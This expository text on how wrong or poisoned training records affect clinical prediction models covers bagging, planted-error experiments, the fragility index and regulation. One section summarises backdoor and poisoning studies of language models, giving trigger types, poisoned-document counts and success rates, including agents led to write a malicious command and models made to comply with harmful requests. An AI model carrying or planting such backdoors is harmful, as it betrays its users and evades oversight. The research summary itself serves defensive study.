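An analyst can also make an algorithm stable by bagging, which trains the model on many random samples of the data and averages the predictions. In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023), Soloff, Barber and Willett prove that this works for any algorithm whose predictions stay within a fixed range, as predicted risks do. For every training set of n records and every new case, at most a share δ of the records can each change the prediction by more than ε if removed alone.

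The proof works even if the underlying algorithm is unknown, because the averaging step is known. Suppose that each sample contains a random half of the records, risks lie between 0 and 1, and there are enough samples to make the random error in the average negligible. Then the squares of the changes in the prediction from removing each record in turn add up to at most about 1/4. At most 25 records can therefore change the prediction by more than 0.1 when removed individually, because the squares of 26 such changes would total more than 0.26. This limit is the same for a thousand records or a million, so the share of such records falls as the data set grows.

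This guarantee is a form of average-case stability, so a few records can still have very large effects. If the underlying algorithm predicts a risk of 1 when one particular record is in its sample and 0 otherwise, the bagged risk is 0.5, and removing that record lowers it to 0. With a threshold of 0.4, the radius is zero. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2023) extends the guarantee, for samples drawn without replacement, from one record to groups of m records.

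The guarantee also doesn't limit the variation that the bootstrap measures, because redrawing all the records changes the data much more than removing one. The default random forest in the GUSTO-I experiments was bagged and trained on 752 records, yet a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.1 could receive anything from 0 to 0.5 after resampling.

Smaller samples can give bagging a worst-case guarantee against deletions as well. If each sample contains a fraction q of the records, removing k records affects at most a fraction kq of the samples and moves the average risk by at most kq. With samples of 100 from 10,000 records, q is 1%, and a prediction with a margin of 0.2 survives any 19 deletions. With samples of half the records, the bound for a single deletion is 0.5. The stronger guarantee therefore requires small samples, which can reduce accuracy, as limits on global sensitivity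 often do.

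## Experiments that plant errors in the training data

The bootstrap doesn't change any labels or measurements, so researchers have to plant errors to find out what wrong values would do. They corrupt a known number of training records, retrain the model, and compare it with one trained on the original data.

Researchers have to keep the test cases clean and repeat the runs with different random seeds to isolate the effect of the planted errors. The original data usually contain some errors already, so the experiment measures the effect of additional ones.

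Most of these experiments report average performance over many cases, not the robustness radius of any one prediction.

### Random and targeted errors

Suppose 10,000 training records include 100 patients who closely resemble a new patient, and 80 of these 100 are labeled "high risk". A model that follows the majority among them predicts high risk for the new patient. If someone switches the labels of 1,000 records chosen at random from the 10,000, about 8 of the 80 high-risk labels and 2 of the 20 low-risk labels will change. About 74 of the 100 patients will then be labeled high risk, so the prediction will stay the same. If someone instead switches the labels of 31 of the 80 high-risk patients, only 49 high-risk labels will remain and the prediction will change to low risk.

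In general, when every label has the same probability η of being wrong, a group's share of high-risk labels changes on average from p to

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η.

If p is above 1/2 and η is below 1/2, the new share is still above 1/2, so random label errors pull each group towards an even split without reversing its majority, except by chance in small groups. Targeted errors in 0.3% of the data can reverse a group's majority if they are concentrated in that group.

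### Random errors in clinical and laboratory data

Errors in the features work differently, because they blur the distinction between patients. Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025), in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, studied them in the records of 6,794 patients aged 55 or over from All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. Half the patients had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. The models had to predict this diagnosis from other conditions, which the data recorded as present or absent. The researchers left the dementia diagnoses alone and corrupted 5% to 30% of the other values in three ways:

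- They flipped values completely at random.
- They flipped values of some features, but only for the patients with the most conditions recorded among the remaining features.
- They changed only "absent" to "present", so that every error was a false diagnosis.

Logistic regression, a support vector machine and gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) all became less accurate as the errors increased, whichever kind they were, and their c-statistics fell too. The article doesn't mention a clean test set, so some of the drop may come from errors in the test cases.

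The logistic regression's coefficients changed a lot even at the lowest error level. The ten largest averaged 0.75 in the original data, 0.24 with 5% of values flipped at random, and 0.07 with 30% flipped. The coefficient for tuberculosis fell from 0.83 to 0.05 at the 5% level. Part of these drops may be a selection effect, since the largest of many coefficients are often large partly by chance.

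The rarity of some conditions probably explains much of the rest. If 1% of the patients (68 people) had tuberculosis, flipping 5% of the values at random would remove the diagnosis from about 3 of them and give it to about 336 others. Only 16% of the patients with a recorded diagnosis would then have the disease. Hospital coders are unlikely to give one patient in twenty a false diagnosis of tuberculosis, so a 5% error rate in this experiment may damage the data on rare conditions far more than the same rate of real coding errors would.

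In *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers* (2022), Chuah, Kruger and colleagues planted errors in laboratory measurements of blood samples from 159 children, 83 of whom had autism. They trained six kinds of classifier to recognise autism from five substances in the blood. Then they replaced a growing share of the measurements with random values from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, repeating this 1,000 times at each level.

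All six classifiers began with an accuracy above 90% and lost about 4 percentage points for every 10% of values replaced, until their accuracy reached 50%, no better than guessing. Because the decline was nearly linear, Chuah and colleagues suggest that researchers can estimate in advance how much random error a classifier will tolerate. For example, a classifier that starts at 92% and must stay above 80% could tolerate random replacement of nearly 30% of the values. But the team corrupted the data before splitting them into training and test sets, so the estimate reflects errors in both. Accuracy would probably have fallen less on clean test data.

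The random forest had the most variable accuracy. Even without planted errors, its accuracy ranged from 77% to 100% depending on which children were in the training set, while no other classifier fell below 85%. This forest had only 16 trees, and three of its five inputs had failed the researchers' separate test for informative substances. The result is therefore weak evidence about random forests in general.

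### When errors improve performance

*Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* keeps the test data clean and covers many more combinations. It tests 14 kinds of model on 1,000 German credit records and on 12,330 visits to an online shop, where the task is to predict a purchase. Each scenario combines one model, one type of error and one or more affected features. The share of corrupted values rises from 0 to 80% in steps of 20 percentage points, with 30 runs at each level.

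The F1 score measures performance by combining the share of predicted purchases that are real with the share of real purchases that the model predicts. A scenario counts as important if the score changes significantly and deviates from the clean result by an average of more than 5% of that result.

| | Online shop | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 728 | 980 |
| Important changes | 44 (6%) | 77 (8%) |
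| Share of these in which performance rose | 91% | 86% |

Most scenarios had little effect on performance, and the errors that did have an effect usually improved it. In one case, outliers in the time that visitors spent on administrative pages raised the average F1 score of a linear classifier by 87%, although its performance fell sharply when more than 60% of the values were outliers. Only 15.5% of visits ended in a purchase, and the proposed explanation is that the outliers may have happened to make these visits easier to separate from the rest.

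A simpler possibility is that the classifier was badly configured, since a model whose score nearly doubles when someone corrupts one of its inputs was probably making poor use of the clean data. All models used default settings, and this linear classifier, trained by stochastic gradient descent, accounted for 81 of the 121 important scenarios.

The screening may also have missed some harmful errors. It compared the clean results only with those at 80% corruption, so it could exclude a model that did badly at 40% but recovered by 80%. The lowest corruption level, 20%, is much higher than the error rate in most carefully kept records, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether 2% of wrong values would matter.

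### Searching for realistic patterns of error

Errors in real data are seldom spread evenly. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For 91% of these columns, a model could use the rest of the table to predict which values were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9.

They built a system called SAVAGE that searches for the most damaging pattern of this kind. The user specifies what types of error are plausible and the largest share of records they may affect. SAVAGE then repeats three steps:

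1. It picks features that could define an affected group, such as age or family history.
2. It tries different ranges of these features and different error rates, retraining the model each time and using the results to choose the next trial.
3. It keeps the most damaging patterns and adds another feature to each.

The search stops when adding features no longer increases the damage, or when the patterns reach a maximum size. The search needs only the inputs and outputs of the training program, so the program can include steps such as filling in missing values.

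In one test, Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with a pattern of missing values that other researchers had designed by hand. The task was to predict type 2 diabetes from 905 Indian patient records, and the F1 score on clean data was 0.95.

| Records with missing values | F1 score, hand-made pattern | F1 score, pattern from SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The training errors explain the gap between the two columns but not the whole decline, because the test records also had missing values, scattered at random. The damaging pattern removed values from patients who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies, whereas the hand-made pattern did not depend on whether the patient had the disease. Missing values could plausibly depend on the diagnosis, since a doctor who already knows it may order fewer tests. The search may exaggerate the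 damage slightly, because it chooses the pattern that is most damaging on the same test cases used to report the result.

Planted errors can also make estimates of a model's uncertainty unreliable. Zhu and colleagues computed intervals meant to contain the true outcome for 80% of patients, using the same 442 diabetes patients that Azar and colleagues used to test their theorem. The intervals met that target when the training data were clean, but contained the outcome for only 71% of patients after SAVAGE removed about 24% of one feature's values.

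The search requires a lot of computation on large data sets because it retrains the model repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues look for harmful patterns with a simpler, faster model and then test those patterns on the real one. On data sets with millions of records, this made the search more than ten times as fast.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

SAVAGE is designed to lower average performance, whereas a backdoor attack changes the output only for inputs that contain a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Language models may be especially exposed to backdoor attacks because their first training stage, called pretraining, uses enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can publish text on the web.

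Earlier experiments had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual text. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

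The researchers compared the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Backdoor worked |
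|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | yes |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect it. In least-squares regression, by contrast, a result can usually withstand the removal of more data points as the dataset grows.

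Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which might offset the diluting effect of more clean text. Their fine-tuning experiments separate the two effects. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific data set. They used one model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and planted examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A smaller set of experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result.

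A likely explanation is that clean data contain few counterexamples to behaviour tied to a rare trigger. A very simple model might predict gibberish after a phrase as often as gibberish followed it in training. If the phrase occurs only in the 250 poisoned documents, this model predicts gibberish every time, however much other text it was trained on. If the phrase also occurred once in every 10 million tokens of clean text, more data would dilute the attack. The model trained on 12 billion tokens would encounter 1,200 normal uses and predict gibberish 17% of the time. With 260 billion tokens, it would encounter 26,000 normal uses and the figure would fall to 1%.

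In the same way, new records from clinics that had no patients with the rare metabolic disorder did not protect the hospital's prediction from five wrong labels. The fine-tuning experiments also fit this explanation, because the added clean examples were harmless requests and did not train the model to refuse a harmful request after the trigger.

The result applies only to inputs with the trigger. For such an input, the attack's success with 250 inserted documents proves that the radius is at most 249. Its failure with 100 documents does not prove that the model can withstand 100. For an ordinary input, the experiment sets no limit on the radius, because the poisoned models continued to behave normally.

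Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, and they note that more complicated ones may require more data. They also acknowledge that they didn't establish whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples.

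### A fixed fraction, followed by clean training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on text that was 0.1% poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. This training consisted of fine-tuning on examples, learning from people's preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The attack counted as successful if the agent wrote a particular malicious command.

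The trigger was either a rare string in the material accompanying a task or an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. The table gives success rates for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, measured after all the clean training.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

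To get these percentages, Hu and colleagues let the agent respond 32 times to each request and counted a success if any response contained the command. The percentages can therefore be much higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every attempt had the same probability q of success, the reported rate would be 1 − (1 − q)³², and a rate of 92.7% would require a q of only about 8%. If some requests triggered the command more reliably than others, the average per attempt would be higher, possibly as high as 93%. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success.

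All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment shows that larger models were more vulnerable to the same poisoned data. It can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters more, because neither changed between models. The poisoned 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the earlier study.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the poisoned share for the largest model, using only the rare trigger and one random seed. The success rate fell from 20% to 0.8% when they reduced the share to 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the slight rise at the smallest share to chance. Results clearly varied a lot between seeds, because this seed gave 20% at the original share, while the average for three seeds was 10.5%.

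The smallest dose was 2,500 short documents with about 500,000 tokens in total. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues planted, but the effect was far weaker. The agent had to write a specific command instead of gibberish, and it had gone through extensive training on clean data. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these two mattered more. Hu and colleagues also did not test small doses with the ordinary trigger, which clean text is more likely to contradict.

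The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on standard tests, so checking average performance alone would not have revealed a problem. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean models. When requests did not contain the trigger, the poisoned models wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses.

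Clean preference training hardly affected the backdoor with the ordinary trigger, whose success rate fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, the same kind of training disabled a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. That backdoor came from poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data. Errors from pretraining may be harder to remove than errors from fine-tuning, but the two experiments also planted different behaviours and measured them differently.

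### Poisoned medical models

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training data, according to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Unlike the gibberish experiments, the study doesn't depend on a rare trigger, because the planted errors were false medical claims that correct text on the same subjects can contradict. Because it used a fixed fraction, it doesn't show how many false documents a larger data set could contain before harmful answers increased.

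Alber and colleagues also checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about a fifth of the answers it flagged were not harmful.

For other medical systems, much of the evidence comes from experiments outside medicine. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025. The team, based mainly at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and the Technical University of Madrid, concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The review combines findings from these studies with the team's own estimates for hospitals, and the strength of the evidence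 differs greatly between the two.

| Claim in the review | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 samples, success of at least 60% | laboratory experiments and simulations, many with general images or text |
| An attack would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, or for years | expert judgement |
| One compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions | hypothetical scenario |
| Disagreement between different models would reveal an attack | untested proposal |

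Abtahi and colleagues describe eight possible attacks on health care systems and rate their confidence in each. None receives a "high" rating, which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. Five are rated "medium" and three are rated "low".

They also conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on their share of the data. They attribute this to repeated exposure, since training that goes through the data three to five times uses 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times. But repetition doesn't seem to be necessary. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the model was normally trained on each example only once, and the number still mattered far more than the share. Repetition also exposes the model to the clean data more often, so it can't explain why the clean data fails to dilute the poison.

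The distinction matters for one of the review's main scenarios, in which 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million cause a model to miss pneumonia in a particular demographic group. Belonging to such a group is usually not a rare trigger. If the group accounts for 10% of the images and 5% of those show pneumonia, the training set contains 5,000 images of pneumonia in that group. Even if 250 of these are mislabeled, the correctly labeled ones outnumber the mislabeled ones by 19 to 1, and this ratio would stay the same if both the data and the errors doubled. An attacker might still succeed by adding a rare mark or exploiting an unusual subgroup, but the experiments with rare triggers don't show that 250 wrong labels would be enough to make the model miss pneumonia across the whole group.

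## What clinical studies test, and what a decision-support tool would need

Medical researchers already use a measure like the robustness radius, but they apply it to trial results. This measure, the fragility index, is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to become non-significant. *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues, 2014) defined the index, building on a 1990 proposal, and calculated it for 399 trials in five leading medical journals.

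### A trial that one patient can overturn

Their first example is an invented trial in which 100 patients take a drug to prevent heart attacks and 100 take a placebo.

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Heart attack, after one change | No heart attack, after one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 1 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| Placebo | 9 | 91 | 9 | 91 |
| P-value | 0.02 | | 0.06 | |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If 10 heart attacks fell at random among the 200 patients, the chance that either group had at most one would be about 2%, so the p-value is about 0.02. With one more heart attack in the drug group, there are 11 in total, and the chance that either group has at most two is 5.8%. The result is no longer significant, so the fragility index is 1.

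In a second invented trial, 200 of 4,000 patients on a drug have heart attacks, compared with 250 of 4,000 on a placebo. The p-value is again 0.02, but nine more patients in the drug group would need to have heart attacks to raise it above 0.05.

The median fragility index for the 399 real trials was 8, and a quarter of the trials scored 3 or less. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, 53% had lost more patients than their fragility index. These patients' unknown outcomes could in principle have reversed the result, if enough of the patients were in the right group and had the right outcome.

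LIMIT-2, a trial with an index of 1, gave 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks either magnesium or a placebo. Magnesium appeared to reduce deaths by 24% (p = 0.04). Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Walsh and colleagues suggest that doctors might have hesitated to use magnesium if they had known the index, but a p-value of 0.04 was already a reason for caution.

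### How much the index adds to the p-value

A rough formula shows why critics consider the index largely redundant. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by D events and have E events in total. If events are uncommon, chance makes D vary with a standard deviation of about √E, so the result is significant when D is larger than about 1.96√E. Each added event in the group with fewer events reduces D by one. This gives

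fragility index ≈ D − 1.96√E = (z − 1.96)√E,

where z = D/√E determines the p-value. For the larger invented trial, the formula gives 50 − 1.96 × 21.2 = 8.4, which rounds up to the correct answer of nine. It is the margin divided by the change per error, as in the eleven-neighbour vote.

The index therefore depends on the p-value and the number of events. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* reports a correlation of −0.857 between the index and the p-value in 66 trials. Holek, Bdair and colleagues compared reviews from different fields of medicine and found a correlation of 0.95 between the median index and the median sample size.

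Even well-designed trials can have a low index. *The weakness of fragility index exposed in an analysis of the traumatic brain injury management guidelines* reports simulations in which the median of the positive values was 5, and moderately large, adequately powered trials could have an index below 20. The formula explains why. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect has an expected z of about 2.8. With 112 events, the median in the survey by Walsh and colleagues, its index would be about 0.84 × 10.6, or 9. The survey's median index of 8 is therefore close to what to expect from trials planned in the usual way.

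Low values also appear across specialties. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* reports a median of 3 across 18 studies of orthopaedic subspecialties. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it to evaluate results* reports a median of 1.5 and argues that the index came into use without adequate simulations to support it.

In *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R*, Lin and Chu (2022) reply that a measure derived from the p-value will naturally be correlated with it. They consider the index a useful supplement as long as the correlation is not nearly perfect, because doctors find a number of patients easy to understand. They also describe the fragility quotient, which divides the index by the number of patients so that trials of different sizes can be compared.

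A trial with a higher index than another can have a lower quotient. The small invented trial has a quotient of 1/200, or 0.5%, while the large one has a quotient of 9/8,000, or about 0.1%. The large trial can withstand more errors in total than the small one, but only at a lower error rate. If the large trial had ten times as many patients and the same rates of heart attack, its index would rise to about 370 and its quotient to nearly 0.5%.

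The index also depends on the choice of statistical test. Forty of the 399 trials had an index of zero because their results were not significant under Fisher's exact test, which Walsh and colleagues used for every trial. Lin and Chu recommend using the test named in the trial's protocol, since researchers who try several could pick the one that gives the most convenient index.

### Changes that are unlikely to happen

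The index counts every change of outcome equally, even though some are much less likely than others. Lin and Chu note that a healthy patient could more plausibly have developed a common disease than a rare one. *Fragility indices for only sufficiently likely modifications* (Baer, Gaudino and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows only changes whose probability is above a chosen minimum. If the minimum is 5%, for example, the analyst can't change the outcome to a heart attack for a patient whose risk of one was 1%.

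*Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that the patients whose outcomes could reverse a result may be unusual. In its simulated trial, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 untreated patients have an event, and the p-value is 0.49. If seven of those 15 untreated patients had not had the event, the p-value would be 0.03. The index is therefore 7 (written as −7 because the original result was not significant), but all seven belong to a group that makes up only 1.9% of the trial.

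Their stochastic fragility index is the smallest k for which more than a chosen share of all groups of k patients, they suggest half, could reverse the result if some or all of the outcomes in the group changed. In the simulated trial, the result would also become significant if nine treated patients without an event had one. Such patients make up nearly half of the trial, so a random group of 18 will usually contain enough of them. The stochastic index is therefore about 18, compared with an ordinary index of 7.

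### From a trial to a prediction

The fragility index is the size of a minimal flipping set for a trial's statistical significance instead of a patient's prediction. It is easy to calculate exactly because all patients with the same treatment and outcome are interchangeable. In a prediction model, two patients with the same outcome can have very different effects on a third patient's score, so finding the smallest set is usually much harder.

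Comparing the index with the number of patients lost to follow-up is also useful for prediction. A hospital could count the training records whose outcomes are in doubt and check whether a prediction's radius is at least that large. If it is, and nothing else in the training data is in doubt, no combination of corrections to those outcomes could change the prediction.

Restricting the changes to likely ones also makes sense for data errors. But Baer and colleagues consider how likely a patient was to have had another outcome, whereas a check for data errors should consider how likely someone was to record the outcome wrongly. A healthy 30-year-old is unlikely to die after minor surgery, but a clerk might still have entered a death in the wrong record. Meyer and colleagues' method is closer to what a hospital needs because it lets the user say which labels may be wrong.

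For a prediction, the relevant threshold is the risk at which the doctor would change the treatment. A trial's significance threshold has no direct counterpart in a patient's care. One change in the small trial makes the result lose significance, even though the estimated reduction in heart attacks falls from 89% to 78%, which is still a large effect. A model also needs a separate radius for each patient, whereas a trial has one index for its main result.

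### What "robustness" means in healthcare studies

Few medical studies of machine learning use the word "robustness" in this sense. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Béji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 publications and found eight meanings of the word. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether each meaning can involve wrong training records.

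| Concept | Example | Can it involve wrong training records? |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | noise or blur in a scan | sometimes |
| Missing data | some measurements are unavailable | sometimes |
| Label noise | experts disagree about a diagnosis | yes |
| Imbalanced data | very few patients died | no, the records may all be correct |
| Feature extraction and selection | the program selects different features | no |
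| Model specification and learning | the analyst chooses other settings | no |
| External data and domain shift | another hospital uses a different scanner | no |
| Adversarial attacks | someone alters a scan to fool the finished model | no, only the new case changes |

Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and robustness concept. Input perturbations were the most common concept, with 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least common, with 15 (3%).

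The article gives no totals for label noise or missing data, but its other figures allow an estimate. Label noise accounted for 16% of the 269 combinations with deep learning and 13% of the 15 with hybrid models, which is about 45, or 9% of all combinations, plus an unknown number with other models. Missing data accounted for 20% of the 82 combinations with clinical data, or about 16. Since most of the work on missing data used clinical data, the total was probably no more than 6% of all combinations. Researchers therefore studied label noise roughly a third as often as input perturbations, and missing data even less often.

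None of the eight concepts covers whether one prediction would survive a stated number of wrong training records. Label noise comes closest, but Balendran and colleagues define it as uncertainty in the training labels, without limiting the number of errors or referring to a single patient. The search may have missed some relevant studies, because it ended in March 2023 and relied mainly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation". A study that used the word "stability" instead might not have appeared.

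### Responding to a real change in the patient

A decision-support tool must also change its prediction when the patient's condition changes. Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), using models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. One of their two training sets contained 21,139 records, each covering 48 hours, and 13% of the patients had died.

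Researchers took the records of patients who had survived and had healthy vital signs, and changed one or more signs to dangerous values. For example, they kept a patient's breathing rate dangerously high for all 48 hours. They expected the models to predict a high risk of death for these artificial patients, but the models missed 66% of the test injuries.

When only one vital sign was dangerous, logistic regression and a neural network for time series each detected about 38% of the cases. A larger version of the network detected only 22%. Its average predicted risk for patients with very rapid breathing was 5%, below the warning threshold of 22%, and its predictions hardly changed with blood glucose.

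Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, which announced the study, claimed that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if the current models were in use. The experiment doesn't support a forecast that precise. A real patient with dangerously rapid breathing would usually have other abnormal signs that a model could detect. Most of the 177,507 artificial cases also came from five original patients, and the researchers labelled nearly all of the cases from published ranges of vital signs, not from observed deaths. Predicting very low risk for extreme values is still a serious defect in a tool meant to warn doctors.

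These tests changed only the new patient's data, not the training data, so they do not estimate the robustness radius. A large radius would not reveal this defect either, because a model that predicts a low risk for almost every patient may keep doing so after many training records change.

### Two hundred errors in 20,000 records

The number of errors a prediction should survive depends on how many are in the training data. The error rate will vary with the source of the labels. Balendran and colleagues describe labels inferred from prescriptions, labels on which experts disagreed, and labels that software extracted from written reports. A hospital can estimate its own error rate by checking a random sample of records against the original notes.

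Suppose a team checks 400 of its 20,000 training records and finds four wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 1%, or 200 errors in the full set, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55 to 510 errors.

The earlier vote of 33 models to 17 is guaranteed to withstand at most eight wrong labels, far too few if 200 of the hospital's 20,000 labels are wrong. Each of the 50 parts would contain 400 records and, on average, four errors, and only about one part would have none. To guarantee that 200 wrong labels could not change the prediction, wherever they fell, the hospital would need about 400 models that all agreed, each trained on only about 50 records.

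But random errors are unlikely to be the most damaging ones. Changing the labels of three of the eight high-risk neighbours would flip the eleven-neighbour vote. If 200 of the 20,000 labels are wrong at random, the chance that three of those eight are among them is only about one in 19,000.

The risk is much higher if the errors come from one place. Suppose all 200 wrong labels are among the 500 records from one clinic, and five of the eight high-risk neighbours were patients there. Each of the five then has a 40% chance of having a wrong label, and the chance that at least three do is about 32%. The number of errors is the same in both cases, so a hospital can't tell from its overall error rate alone how likely the errors are to have made this patient's prediction wrong.

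### Which test for which worry

The choice of test therefore depends on how the errors might have arisen.

| Worry | Suitable test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered coding slips | Plant random errors at the estimated rate and retrain many times | Errors of this kind seldom change the prediction |
| One faulty site | Retrain without each site in turn | The prediction doesn't depend on any single site |
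| Tampering with up to k records | Compute a certificate for k records | No choice of k records can change the prediction |
| An unrepresentative sample through bad luck | Refit on bootstrap samples | Similar samples would usually lead to the same decision |
| A slip in the new patient's own record | Vary the doubtful entry and run the model again | The decision doesn't depend on that entry |
| A missed deterioration | Change the vital signs to dangerous values | The predicted risk rises when it should |

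To test for scattered errors, a model can be retrained 300 times on data with random errors planted in it. If the prediction never changes, the chance that such errors would change it is probably below 1%. To test for a faulty site, a hospital group with 20 sites needs only 20 retrained models, each leaving out one site. If leaving out a site flips the prediction, someone has to check that site's records, because they may be correct and the site may be the only one that treats the patient's disease.

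To guard against tampering, the hospital has to choose k, perhaps based on how many records one compromised account could alter. Many of the poisoning experiments relevant to medicine used hundreds of poisoned records, so a certificate for eight records would not cover attacks of that size.

A doctor could also see how much data lies behind each prediction. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, estimate how many similar patients a prediction is effectively based on:

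N* = p(1 − p)/σ²,

where p is the patient's predicted risk and σ² is the variance of that risk across refitted models. They propose storing compact versions of the refitted models alongside the main one, so that the tool can calculate N* for each new patient without access to the training data. They tested five kinds of model on American patients from the GUSTO-I heart-attack trial. The models had almost the same overall accuracy, but N* could differ greatly between models and between patients.

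The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong labels could move a patient across the treatment threshold. In the earlier bootstrap example, a patient had a predicted risk of 12%, a treatment threshold of 10% and a σ of 4 percentage points, so N* is 0.12 × 0.88/0.04², or 66 patients, about eight of whom died. If the model simply averaged these 66 outcomes and two of the deaths were recorded by mistake, correcting them would lower the predicted risk to about 9%, below the threshold. Most models weight their records unequally, so this calculation is only a quick warning and can't replace a search or a certificate.

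### Guidelines and the law

TRIPOD+AI, FUTURE-AI and the European Union's AI Act all address how developers should test or describe such a tool, but none requires them to prove that a prediction would survive a stated number of wrong training records.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models. Thomassen and colleagues note that it mentions reporting the uncertainty of individual predictions, which developers have not usually done. A bootstrap interval or an effective sample size would express that uncertainty, but neither limits the effect of wrong labels.

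*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) is a guideline developed over two years with 117 experts from 50 countries. It points out that reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI do not provide best practices for building and using a tool. Robustness is one of its six principles, and its 30 recommended practices cover a tool's whole life, from design to monitoring. As a consensus guideline, it can recommend tests but cannot require them.

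The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, and its obligations take effect in stages. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15 sets no metrics or acceptable limits. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate training data, but does not say how many altered records a system must withstand.

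The Act leaves such details to technical standards. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the only international robustness standard that the EU had adopted by 2025 gave a general overview of methods for neural networks. They recommend that developers state which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. A hospital could then require that a patient's risk category stay the same after any eight relabellings. However, Tamponi and colleagues mainly discuss changes to the input of a finished model. Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, should add tests and metrics, but it also covers only neural networks, not the logistic regressions and random forests used in many of the clinical studies.
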